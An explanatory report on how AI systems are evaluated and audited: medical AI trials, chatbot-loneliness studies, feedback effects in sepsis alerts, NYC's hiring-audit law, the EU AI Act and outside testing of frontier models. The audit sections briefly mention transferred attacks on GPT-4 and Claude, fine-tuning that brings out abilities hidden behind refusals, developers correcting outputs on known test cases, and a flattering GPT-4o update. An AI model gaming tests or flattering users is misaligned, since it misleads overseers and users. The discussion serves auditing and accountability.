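By the second stage, the trial had shown that AI support found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. These results could not show whether women were better off. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding them leads to needless treatment. A single radiologist might also miss a dangerous cancer that a second would have caught, and nobody would know until the woman became ill.

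The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. These cancers are typically more aggressive than other breast cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Researchers could count them only after following every woman for two years.

There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Under the trial's plan, AI support would count as no worse if the data ruled out an increase of more than 20% (a ratio above 1.20), which they narrowly did. But the interval includes 1, so the 12% drop may be due to chance. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the women in the trial, but the result doesn't prove that AI support prevents interval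 cancers. A trial would need more than a million women, about eleven times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of confirming a drop of this size.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Sensitivity here is

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 338 / (338 + 93), or 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and it would be just as large if all the additional cancers were harmless. The expert panel thinks they probably weren't, because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Confirming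 this will require data from later screenings and, eventually, data on deaths.

### Whether doctors lose skills

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors performed without AI after they had started using it for some patients. At four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021, the software was on or off depending on the date. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

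Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to rely on the AI and were less focused without it. But their study was observational, and several other things changed at the same time.

The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors may have found less because they were tired or hurried. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

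The patients changed too. Those in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks unmeasured differences probably remained. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can greatly affect how much they find.

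The detection rate with AI in the later period was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4% without it. A heavier workload or healthier patients could explain why both later rates were lower. But if using AI had made the doctors worse at working without it, other trials could overstate AI's benefit. A trial run only in the later period would have shown a 2.9-point improvement with AI, from 22.4% to 25.3%, because AI would already have lowered the detection rate in its comparison group.

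A Norwegian trial measured performance before doctors used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
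|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant difference between either group's results before they had AI and after they stopped using it.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But the trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors had also gained about two years of practice by the end, which could have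 hidden a loss.

The sepsis hospital could learn from both designs by testing nurses on simulated cases without the tool, first while their ward still uses it and again some months after the ward has stopped. The first test would show what might happen during a computer failure, and the second would show whether skills recover.

### Weeks with a chatbot

Studies of chatbots and wellbeing face a similar problem, because lonely people may seek out chatbots. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik therefore assigned people at random. In early 2026 they asked some of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day, for 28 days, with an AI tool of their choice. The others carried on as usual. The researchers preregistered their main outcomes, including life satisfaction and a standard loneliness scale.

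*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a study that randomly assigned 12,365 participants to a month of chatbot conversations or to a control group. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. The random assignment makes this strong evidence that a month of such conversations did some harm on average. It is weaker evidence about people who choose to use a chatbot, since the participants were following an instruction.

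*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a smaller experiment, assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days, and found no significant overall effect on their social health. This is compatible with the French result, because a smaller experiment can miss a small effect. With 183 people in two equal groups, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a measure of wellbeing. With 12,365 people, it has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.05.

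A study's result also depends on its comparison group. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, had 296 new university students spend two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting another student or writing a short journal entry. Texting another student reduced loneliness more than texting the chatbot did. A company that compared its chatbot only with journaling would not have found this.

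*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to conditions that varied how the chatbot communicated and what people talked to it about. The assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Because the amount of use was not randomly assigned, the second finding is no stronger than one from a study that only follows users over time. Heavy use may have made people lonely, or people who were already lonely may have used the chatbot more.

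### A year with a chatbot

The longer studies of 2026 all have this weakness. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used the chatbots intensively tended to continue, and those using them more intensively at the second survey had lower wellbeing and spent less time with others in person. The associations were small. Each additional standard deviation of intensity at the start was associated, through continued use, with wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later.

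Zhang and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that chatbots displace human company, which would fit the French findings. But they measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with later chatbot use and wellbeing, so the order of events is unclear. Someone who became unhappy in the spring might have withdrawn from friends and then turned to a chatbot.

The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers had recruited them. People who had used chatbots intensively and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but such a correction can't show what happened to the people who dropped out.

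Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries up to four times over 12 months. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, they report that increased chatbot use predicted more loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. They describe their analyses as exploratory. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

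### How far weeks can stand in for years

Suppose a month of chatbot use raises loneliness by 0.1 points on some scale. After a year, the effect might have faded to zero because people got bored with the chatbot, stayed at 0.1, or grown by 0.1 every month to 1.2 as people lost touch with friends. The one-month result is consistent with all three.

Some evidence suggests that the effect fades, and some that it lasts. About a quarter of the people who returned to Zhang and colleagues' survey had stopped using the chatbots, so the effect may have faded for them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 3,534 people in which, over four weeks with relationship-seeking chatbots, how much people liked the chatbots diverged from how much they wanted them. Such a habit could last for years, because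 people showed signs of continuing to want the chatbots even though using them brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

A short trial is most useful when its measure reliably predicts the outcome that matters. In colonoscopy, patients are less likely to develop bowel cancer later if their doctor tends to find more adenomas. Yet the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* warns against assuming that AI prevents cancer just because it helps doctors find more adenomas. Many of the extra adenomas are tiny, and no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

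Researchers can also follow the groups after a short trial ends. In the MASAI trial, researchers used AI to read each woman's images once, then followed the women for two years to see the consequences. The French researchers could survey their participants again in 2027, though by then many in the control group may have started talking to chatbots too. A simpler precaution is to measure outcomes every week during the trial, since an effect that is still growing in week four is more worrying than one that peaked in week one.

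### When a system changes its own results

A good warning can make itself look wrong. Suppose that, without any alerts, 100 patients in a month would develop sepsis. The tool flags 85 of them, and early treatment prevents 40 of those cases. The records then show only 60 cases, 45 of them flagged. If the tool gives alerts on 280 patients in all, the same model produces two very different sets of figures:

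| | If nobody acts on the alerts | If doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sepsis cases | 100 | 60 |
| Cases flagged | 85 | 45 |
| Cases missed | 15 | 15 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% |
| Alerts that look false | 195 | 235 |
| Share of alerts that look right | 30% | 16% |

In general, if treatment prevents p of the flagged cases, the records show a sensitivity of

(85 − p) / (100 − p)

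More effective treatment makes the tool look worse. If treatment prevented more than 50 cases, the recorded sensitivity would fall below 70%, and under its own rule the hospital would have to stop using a tool that was preventing half of all sepsis.

Retraining can turn this misleading result into a real fault. The 40 patients whose sepsis was prevented appear in the records as people without sepsis, although they had clear warning signs. A model trained on these records would learn to underestimate the risk of sepsis in patients with those signs, and might stop giving alerts for them.

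Alerts can also make a tool look better. Suppose they lead doctors to test more of the flagged patients and record 20 mild cases that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The tool would then have flagged 65 of 80 recorded cases, or 81%. Two large errors would have mostly cancelled each other out, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that little had changed since the silent test.

The simplest remedy is to track the number of missed cases as well as the percentage caught. In the table, the number missed stays at 15 because treating flagged patients doesn't affect those the tool missed. If it rose to 25, that would probably mean that the tool had got worse or that more patients were falling ill, for example in a bad flu season.

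The hospital should also compare the total number of sepsis cases and deaths on wards with and without alerts. A chart of sensitivity can't show a fall from 100 cases to 60, which is the benefit the hospital bought the tool for. On wards still waiting for alerts, the tool can run without showing them to staff, so treatment prompted by alerts won't affect its measured sensitivity there.

Once every ward has the tool, the hospital could withhold alerts for a random tenth of admissions. This would measure the tool's effect fairly, but about ten of those patients a month would develop sepsis, and the alerts would have prevented it in four of them. The hospital could reasonably refuse, or limit the trial to patients with scores close to the alert threshold, where it is least clear that an alert helps. The results would then apply only to those patients.

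For retraining, the provider can use records from the silent period, or mark patients treated after an alert as having an unknown outcome. It shouldn't leave them out, because the remaining records would contain too few patients with clear signs. Statisticians can use similar untreated patients to estimate what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment, provided that such untreated patients exist and the hospital has recorded the time of each alert and treatment.

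### Effects that no single organisation can see

Some effects appear only when many people or organisations use AI. Suppose two firms have 100 employees each. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other and grows to 110, while its rival shrinks to 90. Comparing the two would suggest that AI created 20 jobs, although the total hasn't changed. Neither firm's records could reveal the mistake, since they cover only its own staff.

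Chatbots raise the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone spends an evening with a chatbot, their friends and family lose company too. A trial that assigns individuals would miss this loss if the friends were outside the study. If the friends were in the control group, they would make that group lonelier, and the chatbot would look less harmful than it is. Researchers can avoid some of this by assigning whole schools or towns, but that requires many more people and a way to limit chatbot use in some of them.

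Effects on public debate are even harder to measure. A company can count how often its chatbot gives a one-sided answer, but it cannot tell whether voters' opinions across a country have become more similar after they consulted several chatbots, read automated summaries and saw posts chosen by algorithms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess their effects on civic debate and elections, but each platform assesses only its own services.

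Public bodies and academic researchers are mainly responsible for measuring such effects. National statistical offices collect data on jobs, wages and hours, and can ask employers whether they use AI. University researchers run long surveys of opinions and social life. In medicine, registries collect results from many hospitals. Norway's national registry of colonoscopies supplied the data for Pedersen and colleagues' trial, and such a registry could reveal a decline in detection across a country.

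These sources show trends more clearly than causes. If employment among young translators falls, the reason could be AI, a recession or a change in trade. Comparisons work best while some regions, hospitals or firms have adopted a system and others have not. Statistical offices therefore need to record now who uses which kind of AI, because once nearly everyone uses AI, there will be no comparison group left.

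### Models that change during the study

MASAI took almost five years from the first participant to the final result, and the software changed during that time. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were practically the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

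A comparison on stored images takes much less time than a new trial and can show whether an old result is likely to carry over. Here, it gives some reassurance that version 2.1 is no worse at recognising cancers, but little reason to expect fewer interval cancers. It cannot show how radiologists respond to the new scores.

Chatbots are harder to compare in this way because the conversation depends on what the user says next. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's internal records, so they could not tell whether its models or rules had changed during their study. If users became lonelier in the eighth month, an update in the seventh might have been the cause. A provider can help by giving researchers the date and version of every change. Releasing an update to a random half of its users several months before the rest would also create a staggered trial with little extra work.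 OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update was a much shorter comparison of this kind.

Researchers can also choose a question that remains useful when the models change. The French participants picked their own AI tools, so the experiment tested the effect of having personal conversations with AI in early 2026, and its result doesn't depend on any one product remaining available. However, the experiment can't show which tool did the most harm. The ten hospitals that introduce the sepsis tool in random order could likewise study the effect of having an up-to-date tool, whatever the version. They would still need to record the version behind every alert so that they could trace a sudden change in nurses' skills or patients' outcomes to an update.

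## Letting outsiders check

The sepsis tool's provider wants to sell it, and the managers who bought it may not want to admit a mistake. Both could run every check honestly and still fail to convince a patient's family, who cannot tell an honest report from a selective one. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical when companies assess their own systems, because self-assessment has a poor record in other industries. Public information about AI systems rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

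### What an outside check needs

A checker needs access to the evidence and the skill to interpret it. A statistician can calculate how many sepsis cases the tool caught, but needs doctors to judge which patients had sepsis. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or work in groups when they lack some of the necessary expertise.

Independence is harder to arrange, because companies often pay their own auditors. If a faulty tool has a 20% chance of getting past any one auditor, a provider that hires five and publishes only the best report has a 67% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and an auditor. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that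 could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Researchers who test a system without an invitation may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. A safe harbour, which is a legal or contractual promise not to punish research done in good faith, can protect them. Brundage and colleagues would limit it to auditors who follow established good practice. Employees need protection too, since they may be the first to know about a fault.

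The auditor must also be free to publish. If the provider can veto a report, outsiders can't tell whether a missing report means that the auditor found nothing wrong or that the provider disliked the findings. The provider can reasonably ask to correct factual errors and keep secrets out of the public version, as long as its board and, where necessary, a regulator receive the full report.

Finally, somebody has to be obliged to act on what an auditor finds. If the tool turns out to catch only 60% of sepsis cases, the hospital's rules should already state who switches off the alerts.

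### What each level of access can settle

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish levels of access that allow different kinds of test:

| Access | What the auditor can do | Claim about the sepsis tool that the auditor could test | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Choose inputs and see outputs | It catches at least 80% of cases in these stored records | Failures on inputs that nobody tried |
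| Some internal information ("grey-box") | Also see, for example, the probabilities behind an output | Its language model is rarely unsure whether a note mentions an infection | Why the model is sure |
| The model's internals ("white-box") | Inspect every calculation, and retrain a copy | It does not infer a patient's ethnicity from the readings | Whether a better method would find such an inference |
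| Documents, data and staff ("outside-the-box") | Read training data, code and internal test results, and question the developers | The provider reported every test it ran | Whether the documents are complete |

Query access is enough to check a claim about how often a system is right, provided the auditor also has the correct answers. The Michigan researchers who found that Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases needed its scores and the hospital's records, but not access to its inner workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls query access the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives direct evidence about the system being audited. This evidence is weaker if the developer knows the questions in advance because, as Casper and colleagues point out, the developer could correct the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

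Querying a model is also a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose a model fails on one in a million ordinary inputs. An auditor who tries 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. With access to the internals, the auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and keep making the changes that move the output towards a failure. This works very well for images. It is harder for text, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, though researchers have found approximations. Auditors who can only query a model can get some of the same benefit by developing an attack on an open model and trying it on the closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came about this way.

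The internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' political views. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but one with access to the internals can train a second program to tell from the chatbot's internal activity whether a user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If that program does no better than guessing, the chatbot probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics. However, the second program might be too weak to find the information, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

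Retraining a copy of a model tests a different claim, that the model lacks some dangerous ability. A chatbot that refuses to discuss weapons may still have the knowledge, and further training on a few examples can bring it out. Testing only for refusals would miss this hidden ability, which matters most when a developer publishes the model or a thief could steal it.

Some faults lie outside the model. Querying the public version of Claude could not have revealed that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off on its contractors' platforms. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including systems that only its staff use. For advanced AI in general, they recommend their lowest level of assurance, which they consider the best of current practice. They want the leading companies to move soon to the second level, where auditors see more internal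 information and rely less on what the company tells them.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when a law requires an outside check but not the other conditions. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

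Under *The Rules of the City of New York*, no one who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool may audit it. The auditor also may not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. However, the employer still chooses and hires the auditor.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two:

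impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 20 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men, the selection rates are 20% and 30%. The impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30 ≈ 0.67, and for men it is 1. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

US employment regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. A ratio of 0.67 would therefore warrant a closer look. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.67 and keep using the tool, although anti-discrimination laws still apply.

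With 100 applicants of each sex, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.67 runs from about 0.41 to 1.09, so the difference could be due to chance. With 1,000 of each, it would run from 0.57 to 0.78. The city's definition does not require an interval. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the rejected applicants could do the job, so a tool that picked people at random would score close to 1 even though it would be useless to the employer.

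According to National Law Review, the auditor may leave a group out of the calculation if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must then include the reason for the omission, the group's size, and its selection or scoring rate.

### What the law leaves to employers

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and have different duties if only one of them gives an interviewer's opinion slightly more weight than the software's score. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no practical way to find out how the employer weighs its criteria.

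Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, about five months after enforcement began. The students found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). An employer with no audit on its website may be ignoring its duty, but it may also use no such tool, have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or have hidden the audit on an obscure page. The public therefore cannot tell whether the employer is complying, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

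Employers also have a reason not to publish poor audit results. The penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. An employer whose audit shows a low ratio might prefer to risk the penalty. Nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. That may mean the tools treat groups similarly, or that employers with worse results did not publish them.

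Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits published by early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, though more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers and auditors replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, erasing the record of any change.

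Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and leaving them out can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 120 of 400 men (30%), 100 of 400 women (25%), and 40 of 200 people who did not give their sex. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.83. If all 200 people who did not give their sex were women, the ratio would be 0.78, below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. If the 40 of them who advanced were men and the other 160 were women, it would be 0.49. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

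### How the city enforced it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the department's first two years of enforcement and judged it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of state auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. It also reports that the department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

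The department knew it lacked technical expertise and had arranged for help from the city's technology office, but Cunningham and Witt (2026) report in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that it did not use this help consistently. They also report that the department received very few complaints. This is weak evidence that employers were complying, because applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists.

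The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reported that the department had gained money and staff under a new commissioner, and told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement in general. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but this law would still allow an employer to use a tool with a ratio of 0.67.

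By contrast, Connecticut's law on hiring tools, in force from October 2027, requires employers to tell applicants about a tool but does not require an audit. According to Cunningham and Witt, courts may take an employer's testing for bias into account in a discrimination case. This gives employers a reason to test, but a court can act on what it finds only after somebody has sued.

### Conformity assessment in the European Union

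The EU AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach to New York's. It sets requirements that a high-risk system must meet, but it lets many providers decide for themselves whether they have met them. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. Article 43 determines who carries it out:

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, exams and credit | The provider |
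| Listed biometric uses, such as recognising faces, if the provider has fully applied the official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Listed biometric uses, if the standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| Products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's law requires, often a notified body |

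A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. A provider that assesses itself checks its quality management, its technical documentation, and whether it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. A CE mark on software that sorts job applications therefore does not mean that anyone outside the company has examined it.

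Notified bodies can examine the training and test data and run their own tests. If every other reasonable means has failed, they can demand access to the model, including its parameters. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, but must declare that it has not made the same application to another one, which makes it harder to try several and pick the most favourable result. The sepsis tool would probably go to a notified body, because EU medical device law requires one for most software that informs treatment.

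The notified-body system isn't ready yet. The rules for approving these bodies have applied since August 2025, but the European Parliament's research service lists missing standards and the need to set up national governance among the problems that led to the 2026 amendment. Until the relevant standards exist, makers of biometric systems cannot assess their own systems, so more of them will need a notified body.

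By October 2026, the European Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points developers to a code of practice, but following the code does not create a legal presumption that a model complies.

### Outside tests of the most advanced models

Most outside testing of the leading models still depends on the developers' consent. For an evaluation METR published in August 2025, OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-5 and the model's written reasoning, along with some information about how the model was trained. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. Anthropic had a similar right to approve METR's 2026 review of its Risk Report. Readers can take these conditions into account because METR disclosed them, but they cannot know what an evaluator might have left out to avoid a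 dispute.

Government institutes have sometimes had deeper access. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses websites on a person's behalf. An attacker could have combined the flaws with a known weakness to take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, using unreleased prototypes and versions of the models that do not refuse requests, and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. The repairs that followed these checks are good evidence of their value, but the public saw only a summary of the findings.

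In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that there is one in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

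The government can therefore act on what it finds, a power most outside evaluators lack. But the public cannot judge whether the government acts on good evidence. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose details of the framework. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell which tests a model must pass or whether the government treats competing companies alike.

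Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public collection of testing materials. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices and arrangements, according to the text on the Government of the Netherlands' page *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). This commitment is weak, because a developer could turn an evaluator away by saying that the test was not appropriate, and nobody could show that it had broken its promise.

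The declaration also sets no deadlines. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government lists nine of each, including Britain and Japan. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft appear on both lists.

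### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders access. A copy of a model's parameters would let a thief run the model without its safeguards, and training methods are trade secrets. Audits also take time, and a developer may fear that a rival will release its model first. Google made a less convincing argument for limiting access in 2021, when it told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is plausible when outsiders want to check accuracy, which they can do with queries, but not when they want to check what data the company used.

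Several arrangements reduce the risk of leaks:

| Arrangement | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to internals | The auditor sends a program to the developer's servers and receives only the results | Some results could allow the auditor to reconstruct the model |
| A mock model | The auditor develops tests on a substitute, and the developer then runs them on the real model | The auditor must trust the developer to run them properly |
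| A secure room | The auditor works at the developer's offices and takes no copies away | Travel and cost |
| Contracts and professional rules | Confidentiality terms, training and penalties for leaks | They punish a leak but cannot undo it |

Other fields already let outsiders inspect sensitive sites and records. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors routinely see confidential accounts under strict rules. A developer's own staff may pose a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors do, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. If outsiders only need to check which model produced an output, they can use a cryptographic proof that doesn't reveal the model.

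Even with remote access, someone has to settle disputes. A developer might reject a request because the results would reveal part of the model, or because they would be embarrassing, and the auditor cannot always tell which. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure in which a developer can object to a particular request and have someone rule on it. That person would need to be independent of both sides.

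Delay is easier to reduce. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing what changes slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, at regular intervals, and using automated checks for what changes quickly. Auditors would then need to review only what had changed in a new release. With standard contracts, auditors and developers would also not have to negotiate new terms for every model.

The hospital has the most influence over such terms before it buys the sepsis tool. It could require the provider to give an auditor it chooses access to the model in a secure room, supply documents within two weeks, and let the auditor publish the results after allowing 30 days to correct errors. A small hospital may not be able to insist on these terms alone, but a group of hospitals could adopt the same contract and share the cost of one audit. Each hospital would still have to test the tool on its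 own patients.
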